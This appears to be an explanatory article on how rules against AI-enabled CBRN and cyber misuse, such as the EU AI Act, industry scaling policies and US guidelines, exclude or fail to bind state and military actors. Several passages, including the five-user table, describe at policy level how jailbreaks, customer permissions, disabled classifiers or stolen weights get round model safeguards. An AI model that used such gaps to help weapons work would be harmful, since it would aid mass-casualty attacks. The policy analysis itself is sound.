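# The exclusion of state and military actors from rules against AI weapons misuse

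## What the rules against AI weapons misuse cover, and how a state can fall outside them

Governments and AI companies have written rules meant to stop AI models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction or attack computer systems. A weapons-misuse provision is any such law, guideline or policy clause. Its drafters usually have terrorists, criminals or lone individuals in mind. States run the largest weapons programmes and many of the most skilled hacking units, yet they often fall outside these provisions, sometimes because the drafters exempted them and sometimes because the drafters described the danger in a way that leaves them out. However, some provisions name nation states as a threat, and some use wording that applies to any user.

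### The dangers and the safeguards

The weapons in question are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). Chemical weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin, poison people. Biological weapons spread disease or toxins, and radiological ones scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that biosecurity specialists told it that making such weapons takes knowledge and skill, often fails, and tends to have one or more bottleneck steps. Most of the help a model could give would therefore come through repeated exchanges over a long period, which is a greater worry than a model reciting a formula.

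Cyber misuse means using a model to carry out or assist attacks on computer systems. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers, separates three effects. Automation lets an attacker mount more attacks with the same people, attainment raises the share of attacks that succeed, and accessibility brings in people who could not have attacked before. In the draft's example of automation, a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's working time. Each attack then takes 80% of the old effort, so the attacker can mount 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many, and the added risk is a quarter of the harm that this type of attack already does. The draft warns that the real relation won't be so simple, since the extra targets may be harder to break into and easier attacks may tempt more attackers. Only accessibility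 concerns new attackers, while automation also helps existing ones, including intelligence services as well as gangs.

Developers start with capability tests. They ask the model about laboratory work, have novices attempt steps of a biological protocol with its help, or ask it to find a flaw in code. A result above a threshold triggers protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

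Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model will often comply if someone rewords the request or adds text to it, a trick known as a jailbreak. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that check what users type and what the model answers, and block the dangerous part. Anthropic built its classifiers by sorting uses into prohibited, permissible but close to dangerous, and clearly permissible, generating artificial examples of each, and training a language model on them. When they launched in May 2025, they covered only biological weapons. Slower, more thorough monitoring backs up the classifiers. It can find jailbreaks they missed, but it cannot retract answers users have already received.

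Developers also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines without a classifier or monitor. Anthropic requires a second person to approve each employee's access to the weights, and it limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Because the weights are very large files, a low enough limit should give the company time to notice a theft. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term defence-in-depth for layering safeguards like these so that one may catch what another misses.

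### State actors, non-state actors and proxies

A state actor is a government body, an armed force or an intelligence service, or anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities the resolution covers.

The resolution is also an early example of a weapons rule that targets non-state actors rather than states. The Council adopted it unanimously to fill what the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* (2021) describes as a gap in international law concerning the risk that terrorists might obtain weapons of mass destruction. Its first two operative paragraphs require states to give no support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass and enforce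 laws that forbid such actors to make or acquire them. The Council did not set new limits on states' own arsenals and only encouraged members to carry out the disarmament treaties they had already joined. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) traces how a broader counter-proliferation initiative shrank to a text acceptable to the Council's five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons.

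Under this definition, whether someone is a state actor depends on whether they act with lawful authority, not on whether they wear a uniform or receive government pay. An army chemist who sells nerve agent on the side is a non-state actor for that sale. A private company that hunts for software flaws on an intelligence agency's orders is a state actor while it does so. The definition fits proxies less neatly. These are nominally private groups or firms that act for a state or with its tolerance. Tolerance is not authority, so a gang that the police merely leave alone is a non-state actor. A gang that follows secret government orders is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether authority that a government denies having given can count as lawful. Real contractors and hacking groups often work under such unclear arrangements.

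### Four ways to leave a state out

A scope exemption is a clause that excludes an activity, such as defence, from a rule. The best-known example is Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which excludes military, defence and national-security uses from the Act. Because the exemption depends on the activity, it applies however broadly the rest of the law describes the danger.

An actor-limited risk definition excludes the state earlier, when the drafters decide what counts as a danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons at models that significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's equivalent threshold, quoted in the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concerns help to "novice" actors. A government laboratory full of specialists fits neither description,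 so a model that doubled the laboratory's productivity without helping beginners would not cross either threshold.

The usual justification is marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to compare a model with the tools an attacker would have without it, and notes that some actors already have a high chance of success by certain routes, such as making a known pathogen in a professional laboratory. That is a fair reason to spend most effort on novices, but it is weaker where a model offers experts something new. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for such models, which applies if they could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

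How much such wording excludes depends on its context. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined risky models partly by whether they lowered the barrier for "non-experts" to obtain CBRN weapons. But the words "such as by" made this an example of a broader test of serious risk to security, which a model that helped only experts could still have met. The order's clause on cyber operations named no type of attacker, and neither does OpenAI's cyber threshold. In these texts, then, the limit to unskilled users appears only in the wording on chemical and biological weapons, and the cyber wording would also cover a ministry of defence.

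An assumed attacker is the adversary a safeguard is designed to stop, with a stated level of skill and money. If that adversary is weaker than a state, a state can get through. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* gives unusually exact figures for one. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These duties apply to providers of the most capable models and include assessing and reducing large-scale risks. Developers who sign the code must protect their model weights against several threats, including "non-state external threats". The glossary equates these with about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who have their own attack infrastructure but no prior access to the target. This is a minimum, since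 the same measure also requires protection against insiders and "other expected threat actors", and a developer who expects foreign spies would have to plan for them.

Anthropic's 2025 security standard covered theft by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and untargeted state-sponsored campaigns. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, and roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. Anthropic justified this on the ground that testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm", and did not claim that it could keep these attackers out. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), the company extended its rules in March 2025 by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop CBRN weapons. In May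 2025 it narrowed the security standard by excluding all state-compromised insiders, where earlier it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones. The 2026 policy recommends that, once AI can automate research in key fields, developers show that even users "backed by top-tier states" would gain no significant help towards catastrophe, but it presents this as a goal for the whole industry that Anthropic cannot promise to meet alone.

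The US draft is similarly mixed. Its appendix on chemical and biological misuse distinguishes state from non-state actors, but its sample profiles cover only non-state ones: an organised violent group, a lone scientist with a doctorate, and an individual or small group with little expertise. The cyber appendix treats hackers associated with nation states as a standard category of attacker, and a footnote in the main text reminds developers that a criminal organisation and a nation state may use the same capability differently.

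A customer permission is a contract term that lets a government customer do what other users may not. The technical means already exist. Anthropic can switch off certain classifiers for organisations it has vetted, while still monitoring their use and keeping the right to switch the classifiers back on. The company designed this for legitimate science that resembles weapons work, but a developer could use the same mechanism for a defence ministry.

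A rule that mentions no actor is different from all of these. Whether it covers a government depends on whether its wording still applies when the user is one. The Commission's chapter describes the CBRN risk as lowering barriers for "malicious actors" or increasing the impact they can achieve. Both parts of that description can fit a state programme, especially the second. One might argue over whether a government that acts within its own law is "malicious", but no clause in the chapter settles that in the government's favour. A scope exemption elsewhere can, and the Act that the chapter serves has one.

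It also matters which state a rule leaves out. A scope exemption or a customer permission normally favours the rule-maker's own forces and those of its allies. Even where the wording of an exemption would fit a foreign army, foreign hackers still face the ordinary criminal law. A rule that assumes a weak attacker mostly benefits rivals, who receive no permission but meet a defence too light to stop them. Actor-limited risk definitions do not distinguish between friendly and rival states. A government might accept an exemption for its own forces and be alarmed by a weak defence against rivals, so "the rules leave states out" can describe two nearly opposite policies.

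### Safeguards that ignore who the user is

A model can refuse requests from state actors even when the written rules exclude them. This can happen with an actor-blind safeguard, a protection built into a model or service that works the same way whoever the user is. A spy who opens an ordinary account and asks for help with a nerve agent gets the same refusal as a teenager. The drafters may have had only the teenager in mind, but the classifier is applied to the request and has no information about the spy's employer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists suspected state-sponsored groups among the users whose operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

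The protection works only while the user has to go through it. A customer permission or an oversight can switch it off. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had access. Stolen weights come without a classifier. A determined user can also try to defeat the safeguards directly. They have improved but remain fragile against sophisticated attacks, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, a summary of the international report's findings. States are well placed to mount such attacks, so even a safeguard that treats every user alike does not hold equally well against all of them.

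### One model, five users

In a hypothetical country, a developer offers the public a model that finds flaws in software and writes the code to exploit them. Such a model is plausible, since OpenAI announced in 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a level above "High" in its framework. The country's law on AI misuse exempts defence and national security, and it defines the danger as help to criminals and terrorists. The developer has secured the weights against a team of ten professional hackers with a budget of a million euros. It has also signed a contract that lets the country's intelligence agency staff use the model against foreign networks with the classifiers turned off. All the state users in the table belong to this country.

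| User | Scope exemption | Actor-limited risk definition | Assumed attacker | Customer permission | Refusals and classifiers on an ordinary account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware gang | Does not free it | Does not free it | Does not free it, unless it outgrows the planned-for thief | Does not free it | Apply |
| Terrorist group | Does not free it | Does not free it | Does not free it, unless it outgrows the planned-for thief | Does not free it | Apply |
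| Intelligence agency | Frees it | Frees it | Frees it: it has the means to steal the weights | Frees it | Apply, but it has no need of such an account |
| The agency's contractor | Frees it while it does the agency's work | Frees it while it does the agency's work | Frees it only if it has the agency's means | Does not free it: the contract covers agency staff only | Apply |
| Army laboratory training its own copy | Frees it | Frees it | Irrelevant: it has no need to steal | Irrelevant: it has no need of a contract | Absent, unless the laboratory builds its own |

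Small changes in a rule's wording can change whom it covers. Had the legislators defined the danger as help to "non-experts", the rule would have excluded the ransomware gang as well as the agency, because the gang's members are experts. The contractor's status can change within a day. If an employee finds a flaw for the agency in the morning and sells another to a private buyer at night, the rule covers the evening's work because it has no lawful authority.

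The army laboratory is the hardest user to apply rules to. The other four users depend on the developer's service or must steal from the developer, so the developer's choices constrain them at least somewhat. The laboratory has its own machines and model weights, so only a rule that binds the state itself would constrain it.

Most of the entries in the third row change if the actor is a rival country's intelligence agency. The agency has no contract, and the exemption was never meant to benefit it. The definition of the danger still omits it, and the security around the weights is still too weak to keep it out. On an ordinary account, it faces the same classifiers as the gang, which gives it a good reason to try to steal the weights.

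## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military and national-security uses

The EU AI Act regulates AI as a product. Most of its duties fall on providers, the companies or public bodies that develop AI and bring it onto the EU market or into use. Others fall on deployers, the organisations that use it. Article 2(3) excludes military, defence and national-security activities from the Act. The duties that concern weapons misuse are in Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models. The legislators did not specify how Article 2(3) and Chapter V interact, and this omission largely determines how much freedom the Act leaves a state.

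### What Article 2(3) excludes

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the three subparagraphs of the provision as the EU adopted it in 2024. Under the first, the Act does not apply to areas outside Union law, where the member states have given the EU no power to legislate, and it may not "in any event" affect the member states' legal powers over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the task. An intelligence agency that hires a private firm to break into foreign networks can rely on this as much as one that uses its own staff. The subparagraph concerns the Act as a whole and does not mention AI systems.

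The second subparagraph excludes AI systems that serve "exclusively" military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Placing on the market means first supplying a system in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. Putting into service includes building a system for one's own use, so without the exclusion, an AI system that an army built for itself could come under the Act. The words "where and in so far" allow the exclusion to cover one activity but not another, even when both involve the same system.

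The third deals with systems abroad. The Act normally applies to foreign providers and deployers if someone uses their system's output in the EU. Without an exception, an American intelligence service that ran a system at home and shared the results with a European ally might have come under EU product law.

According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the exclusion depends on the purpose of the activity, not the kind of body that carries it out. A private company working for an intelligence agency can therefore benefit from it, but a police force looking for a burglar cannot, because the Act covers law enforcement. The Act also covers the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

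The exclusion grew during the negotiations. The Commission's original proposal left out only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* recounts. Slovenia, then chairing the Council of member states' governments, added national security to the exclusion. The final text also contains wording, absent from both drafts, that extends the exclusion to any type of entity.

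### The reasons in Recital 24, and what happens when the purpose changes

Recital 24, a paragraph in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives separate reasons for excluding military and national-security uses. Both rest partly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. According to the recital, public international law already governs the defence policies of the member states and the Union, and is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in military activities. Whether international law actually regulates those activities in practice is a separate question. For national security, the recital cites the operational needs of the work and the national rules that apply to it.

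These arguments concern who should regulate, and the drafters did not claim that a state's use of AI is less dangerous than anyone else's. Their reasoning therefore depends on how good the other applicable rules are. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, test this reasoning on the Netherlands. A 2017 Dutch law lets the intelligence service AIVD use algorithms only to protect national security and the democratic order, and requires accurate data and trustworthy models. They accept that these duties may match some of the Act's own, so adding the Act's would achieve little. But they doubt that the argument holds for member states whose intelligence services have a questionable record. The argument is also weak for weapons misuse, since a duty to use accurate data would not stop an agency from asking a model for help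 with a pathogen.

Recital 24 also covers systems that change hands or purposes. Suppose an army commissions a tool that finds flaws in software. If the police borrow it for a criminal investigation, even for a week, the tool comes under the Act, and the police have to make sure that it complies. A manufacturer that offers such a tool to both armies and banks has to comply from the start. When an army buys a civilian product, the military use falls outside the Act, even if the army modifies the product. Read literally, the recital's last sentence excludes the product itself from the Act. The Commission's guidelines support a narrower reading, in which only the military use is excluded and the provider keeps its duties for all other uses.

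The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggest that a manufacturer could not avoid those duties by labelling a general product "for defence only". The guidelines address a different question, whether a system belongs in the Act's high-risk category, but to answer it the Commission looks at the provider's whole presentation of the system, including advertising, contracts and technical documents. A disclaimer that rules out a use does not help if the rest of the material promotes that use.

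### Systems, models and the weapons duties

The discussion so far concerns AI systems. The Act treats a general-purpose AI model as a component, which becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Recital 97, quoted in *Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models*, calls for the notion of a model to be "set apart from the notion of AI systems".

The weapons-misuse duties apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's published answers to common questions about the Act define these as models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents,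 and protect the model and the computers that hold it. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" used for military purposes but does not mention models. The omission appears deliberate, because other parts of the same article name both. Article 2(6) exempts "AI systems or AI models" that serve only scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing on either before release. A lawyer could therefore argue that the military exclusion does not remove the Act's duties on models. The opposing argument is that, under the first subparagraph of Article 2(3), nothing in the Act may affect the member states' powers over national security, and this covers the duties on models in Chapter V. It would also be odd to exempt an army's chatbot but regulate the model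 inside it. Which argument is stronger depends on who builds the model and for whom.

A model that a company sells both to the public and to an army stays covered by the Act. Chapter V regulates only the provider, whose duties begin when it places the model on the market, and having a military customer does not remove those duties. A special military version is probably covered too, because the Commission treats every version that the same provider derives from one large training run as the same model. A copy that a developer supplies to a defence ministry with its classifiers switched off is therefore still legally the public model. On paper, the developer has to include that copy when it assesses the model's risks.

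It is less clear what the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, could do about it. Under Recital 24, the Act should not affect the ability of armed forces to use a covered system for their own purposes, and an order to switch the classifiers back on would affect that ability. The provider is therefore responsible for the model in general, but the ministry's own use of it may go unexamined.

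The text can be read two ways when a contractor builds a model solely for an army. A sale to a defence ministry is a commercial supply, so on a literal reading the contractor has placed a model on the market and must meet the Article 55 duties. The contractor would argue that it is carrying out a task for a member state. That argument is strong when the work is for an intelligence service, but weaker for ordinary military work, because the first subparagraph protects national security and areas outside Union law and does not use the word "military". It is weakest when a European company builds a model for a foreign army, since the subparagraph protects the powers of the member states.

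The Act could apply to the army laboratory in the earlier example, which trains its own model, even though the laboratory never sells anything. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses that do not affect anyone's rights are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk. Taken literally, this would bring a large enough military model under Chapter V. An army would reply that it is not engaged in commerce, that Article 2(3) excludes the system, and that the Act cannot govern its national-security work. A court would probably accept at least one of these replies, though none has had to decide.

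An army can also start from a model whose weights anyone may download. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change is significant, which roughly means that it took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Retraining a public model on weapons data could take far less. In that case, the army would have no duties as a provider, however Article 2(3) is interpreted.

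The Commission's answers have no entry on military models. Until the Commission or the Court takes a position, a developer can reasonably argue that Chapter V does not apply to it if it serves only armies, but not if it also serves the public.

### How the Court of Justice limits the exception

The Court of Justice has previously limited governments' attempts to exempt national-security measures from EU law. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned telecommunications companies that stored customers' data for security purposes. The Court held that a national measure is not exempt from EU law merely because a state adopted it to protect national security. It also defined national security as the state's interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society, which includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such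 as terrorism. In other rulings cited by the European Commission, the Court found that national security does not cover road safety or the organisation of the courts.

That definition is largely defensive, so it fits an agency that studies a terrorist group's nerve agent better than one that breaks into a foreign company to steal trade secrets. But Article 2(3) also excludes "military" and "defence" purposes, and the Act defines neither word. During the negotiations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked whether peacekeeping or a humanitarian mission would count as military, and the final text does not settle the question.

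In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou reads *La Quadrature* as limiting the exception to purely governmental activity. On this reading, EU law applies when a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches. Article 2(3) extends the exclusion to private bodies, so it arguably contradicts the Court's case law, which would override the Act. Constantino and van der Linden conclude more modestly from the same judgment that the treaty did not require the legislators to exempt national security.

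The modest version is easier to defend. *La Quadrature* was about whether a state could set aside EU rules that already bound the companies. In the AI Act, legislators chose to leave certain activities out of a new law, and the ruling gives little support for a duty to regulate them. The ruling also concerned obligations that states impose on companies, such as orders to telephone companies to store their customers' data, whereas an AI developer may sell to an intelligence agency willingly.

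Vogiatzoglou expects the exclusion to matter less in practice than its wording suggests, partly because other laws still apply. EU data protection law covers private companies' involvement in security work, and it applies to AI systems unless they process no personal data or only that of people outside the EU. This limits surveillance but does little to restrict weapons, because a model that helps design a toxin may process no personal data, and a cyber operation against a foreign power mostly involves foreigners' data.

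The line between national security and public security is also hard to draw. The Court treats a threat to national security as exceptionally serious and as present or foreseeable, while public security concerns the general and permanent risk of disorder and crime. A police unit that uses AI to break into a ransomware gang's servers is enforcing the law and comes under the Act, but an intelligence agency that does the same might not. Vogiatzoglou notes that no manufacturer can know in advance which of these purposes its product will serve, and that keeping separate products for the two markets may not be profitable. If most developers make one product for both, they will be choosing to remain under the Act.

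### What the Code of Practice says about attackers

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, is the voluntary route to meeting Article 55. Regulators presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive. When the Code appeared in July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support, while Meta said it would not sign.

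The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of the part that deals with weapons. Appendix 1.4 describes CBRN risk as the risk of enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents", whoever causes them, so a leak from a government laboratory would qualify. The phrase "malicious actors" appears only in the next sentence, as part of what the risk "includes", and the glossary explains that "includes" introduces a minimum, not a complete list. A government that denied being malicious would therefore still fall within the opening words. The definition of cyber risk has the same structure. It refers to "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which fits a state hacking unit better than an amateur, and its examples include finding software flaws automatically and carrying out attacks at scale.

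Developers applying these definitions can still leave states out. They write scenarios of how each risk might come about, and their testers must be at least as skilled as the "misuse actors" in those scenarios. Testers have to match what a foreign weapons programme could get from the model if a scenario includes one, but not if the only actor is a lone graduate student. The chapter requires "appropriate" scenarios and lets the developer choose the actors, though it lists the capacity of malicious actors among the sources of risk.

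Geography also matters, because the Act defines a systemic risk partly by its significant impact on the EU market, and Article 55 concerns risks "at Union level". Developers must always examine CBRN and cyber risks, but under the chapter, they are to resolve doubts about the list by referring to that definition. An attack on a European power grid clearly qualifies, while a European army's cyber operation against a distant country qualifies less clearly, even if the same model made it possible.

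The limit on the attacker's strength appears in the rules on model theft. Under Commitment 6, developers protect their models against unauthorised access and release, and each writes a Security Goal naming the attackers it intends to keep out. Under Measure 6.1, these must include insiders, "other expected threat actors" and non-state thieves, whom the glossary describes as about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

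A state service could put far more work into a theft than the glossary's thieves. If "several months" means six, ten people put in 60 months of work, and the budget comes to less than €17,000 for each of those months, tools included. A service that assigned 50 people to the same target for two years would put in 1,200 months of work, twenty times as much. The glossary's thieves also start with no access to the target, while an intelligence service may already be inside the network of one of the developer's suppliers. It may also know of software flaws that the vendor hasn't discovered, which the regular updates recommended in the chapter would not fix. And a government with jurisdiction over the developer could order it to hand over the weights, which does not seem to fit the definition's phrase "hostile operation".

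The required measures still offer some protection against such an opponent, because encryption, limits on who can access the weights and regular mock attacks make theft harder for anyone. The insider category has no budget ceiling, so it seems to include an employee recruited by a foreign service. On this point the Code requires more than Anthropic's security standard of May 2025, which excluded all insiders compromised by states.

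Whether a developer must plan for a full state operation therefore depends on the word "expected". The developer decides whom it expects, but it has to describe the goal to the AI Office, explain how its measures meet the goal, and take account of what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. As models become more capable, it is harder to claim that no foreign state would want them. A developer could still set a goal that covers nothing beyond the glossary's ten professionals, and to object, the AI Office would have to rely on the word "expected", which is less precise than the glossary's figure.

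Commitment 6 also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, and it stops applying to a model once the developer publishes its weights. In both cases, a state has no need to steal the weights.

A developer that learns that its model weights have been stolen must tell the AI Office within five days, even if the thief is a state. But Measure 7.7 lets developers redact parts of their risk reports if "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require it. Those laws need not be European, so an American company with a classified contract might have to withhold the passages about its military version from the AI Office.

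### The critics and the replies

Civil-society groups fought the exclusion before the Act passed. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, supported by European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and others, argued that the Act would not have interfered with security policy, because its requirements, mostly that a system be accurate, robust and secure, were basic ones that a security service should want anyway. It also argued that nobody can say in advance that a technology will serve only national security. Its example was Pegasus, spyware nominally for national security that governments allegedly also used in ordinary law enforcement, with human rights violations around the world. The group proposed narrowing the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy, and keeping EU law in force for national security wherever it otherwise applied, but legislators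 adopted neither change.

More recent criticism concerns military technology that moves into civilian use. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi objects that a check at the moment of transfer comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers gathered their data and trained the model. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX adds that military systems keep changing and would need continuous monitoring. The political scientist Justinas Lingevičius says the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. Recital 24 does address them at some length, but it leaves compliance to whoever takes over the system.

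Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that defence ministries impose procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory" for suppliers, and that sovereignty prevents the EU from overseeing armed forces centrally as the Pentagon does. Slijper remains unconvinced. The European Defence Fund pays for projects such as EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million system for managing cyber incidents on military networks. Besliu points out that no EU institution has authority to track what happens to such systems after the funding ends, a gap that shared standards do not close.

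Gambula's reply is persuasive on the worry that military software might be unreliable, because procurement officers want products that work. It is less persuasive on weapons misuse, where the danger comes from a model that works very well. An army that orders a tool for attacking networks will certify it for doing that well. The critics have mostly overlooked this problem too. Their examples are facial recognition, spyware and border control. Their main concern is what states do to people within their reach, and few of them ask whether the Act should stop a European government from using a model to develop a weapon.

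### The changes of 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which took effect on 27 July. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, relaxed some requirements for smaller companies and added new prohibitions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's (2026) list of key changes has no entry on defence or national security. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026) mentions "scope clarifications", but the phrase is too general to show that the legislators reopened the military exclusion. The amended Article 2(1), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still lists systems and general-purpose models separately, which preserves the distinction on which the argument about models rests.

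A second package concerns defence directly. EPRS's *Omnibus V* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes three legislative files intended to cut administrative burdens and speed up military preparations. The Council gave its final approval on 9 October. According to the Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026), the new laws simplify defence procurement and accelerate permits. Neither source mentions a change to the AI Act. The package matters here mainly because of Gambula's argument that procurement rules keep military AI in check in place of the AI Act. The EU has just simplified those rules. It may not have lowered any technical standard, but governments can loosen procurement rules when they are in a hurry to rearm.

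## National-security exceptions in US federal and state rules

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's, so it has no single clause exempting the armed forces from AI rules. Presidents, federal agencies and two state legislatures have issued separate rules, most of which are voluntary or only require disclosure. Some expressly exempt federal work, while others describe attackers in terms that fit a foreign intelligence service but are unlikely to make a developer think of an American one.

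### Executive Order 14110 and the guidelines that followed

The oldest of these texts, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), was in force until 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It directed the Secretary of Commerce to draw up guidelines on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weak points, but excepted "AI used as a component of a national security system".

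US law defines a national security system as an information system, run by a government agency or its contractor, that is used in intelligence, codebreaking, military command or weapons, or is critical to a military or intelligence mission. The definition also covers systems that handle classified information, but not ordinary payroll software, even at the Pentagon.

Like Article 2(3) of the EU Act, the exception depended on what the AI was for, so a company that sold one model to both the public and an intelligence agency would still have received guidelines for the model in general. Because the guidelines were voluntary, the exception withheld advice but did not release anyone from a duty. Its main effect was to leave AI for national security to a separate presidential memorandum.

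The order's definition of a risky model, with its example of lowering barriers for "non-experts", outlasted the order. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, reproduced the definition and the exception in footnotes to its draft guidelines, NIST AI 800-1. The main text has no clause excluding government work, and the statement of scope keeps the order's general test of serious risk to security, the economy or public health but omits the reference to non-experts. Taken alone, that scope covers a model that helps a weapons specialist in a defence ministry.

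In Appendix D, on chemical and biological misuse, the institute again emphasises novices, suggesting that developers look particularly at how a model could lower barriers for "less sophisticated actors". It describes state programmes as having multiple expert scientists, specialised facilities and strategic national objectives, but gives no sample profile of one.

The choice of profiles affects the later steps. The institute recommends uplift studies, experiments that compare how people perform with and without a model's help, with participants whose expertise matches that of the attackers in the profiles. A developer who uses only the non-state sample profiles will learn little about how much the model would help a laboratory with forty specialists. The draft partly addresses this problem for red-teaming. If the testers are weaker than the attacker they represent, the developer can give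 them extra access or break the task into easier pieces. This is a sensible way to approximate a state attacker, but a developer has reason to do it only if its profiles include a state.

The profiles also determine how well a developer guards its model. According to Appendix D, developers may not need the strongest protection for their weights unless they have identified a risk from "sophisticated high-resource actors". The institute proposes tiers of access for legitimate users, with basic identity checks for capabilities that have many ordinary uses. Capabilities with serious potential for harm may also require proof that the user belongs to an institution, which a government laboratory could provide more easily than almost anyone. Even for weaponisation, which the draft classes as "predominantly harmful", the institute proposes highly restricted access and, in the accompanying table,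 describes the legitimate applications as very limited rather than nonexistent.

Companies know little about foreign weapons programmes, so the institute reasonably advises them to work with US government agencies, which know far more and can supply profiles of likely attackers. But a developer's list of dangerous states would then come from the US government, which has no reason to include the United States.

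The best evidence that the draft considers states is Appendix E, on cyber misuse, together with the footnote that separates nation states from criminal organisations. The appendix suggests that developers subdivide both state hackers and financially motivated criminals. One division separates attackers who have their own tools, or who know of flaws the software's maker has not discovered, from those who rely on ready-made tools. Another separates espionage from sabotage. The appendix also lists sellers of undisclosed software flaws, politically motivated "hacktivists" and lone individuals.

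The two appendices probably differ because cyber defenders had already sorted attackers into such groups, and the institute encourages developers to use their categories. Nobody publishes a comparable catalogue of secret biological programmes. However, the cyber appendix is written from an American point of view. It covers the risk of "malicious" offensive activity, and the harms developers are asked to estimate include those to US national security interests. A US operation against a foreign ministry's network would be hard to classify as either.

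The January 2025 text is a draft for public comment, and no developer has to follow it. It lost its basis in Order 14110 when that order was rescinded the same month. It still had some legal basis because it also cites the National AI Initiative Act, which the rescission did not affect, and the memorandum on national security. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Developers can still use the draft as advice, but it is weak evidence that the US government today expects companies to plan for state attackers.

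### Rules for the government's own use of AI

In October 2024, President Biden issued the separate memorandum that section 4.8 of Order 14110 had called for. *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* is addressed to the heads of the intelligence agencies, among others. It covers the government's own systems and also directs the AI Safety Institute to advise developers on testing.

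A companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security, set the rules for agencies and listed prohibited uses of AI. Most of the prohibitions protect individual rights. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. One prohibition did cover nuclear weapons, requiring agencies to keep a human involved in actions critical to the president's decisions to begin or end their use. It does not stop a weapons laboratory from using a model to design a warhead.

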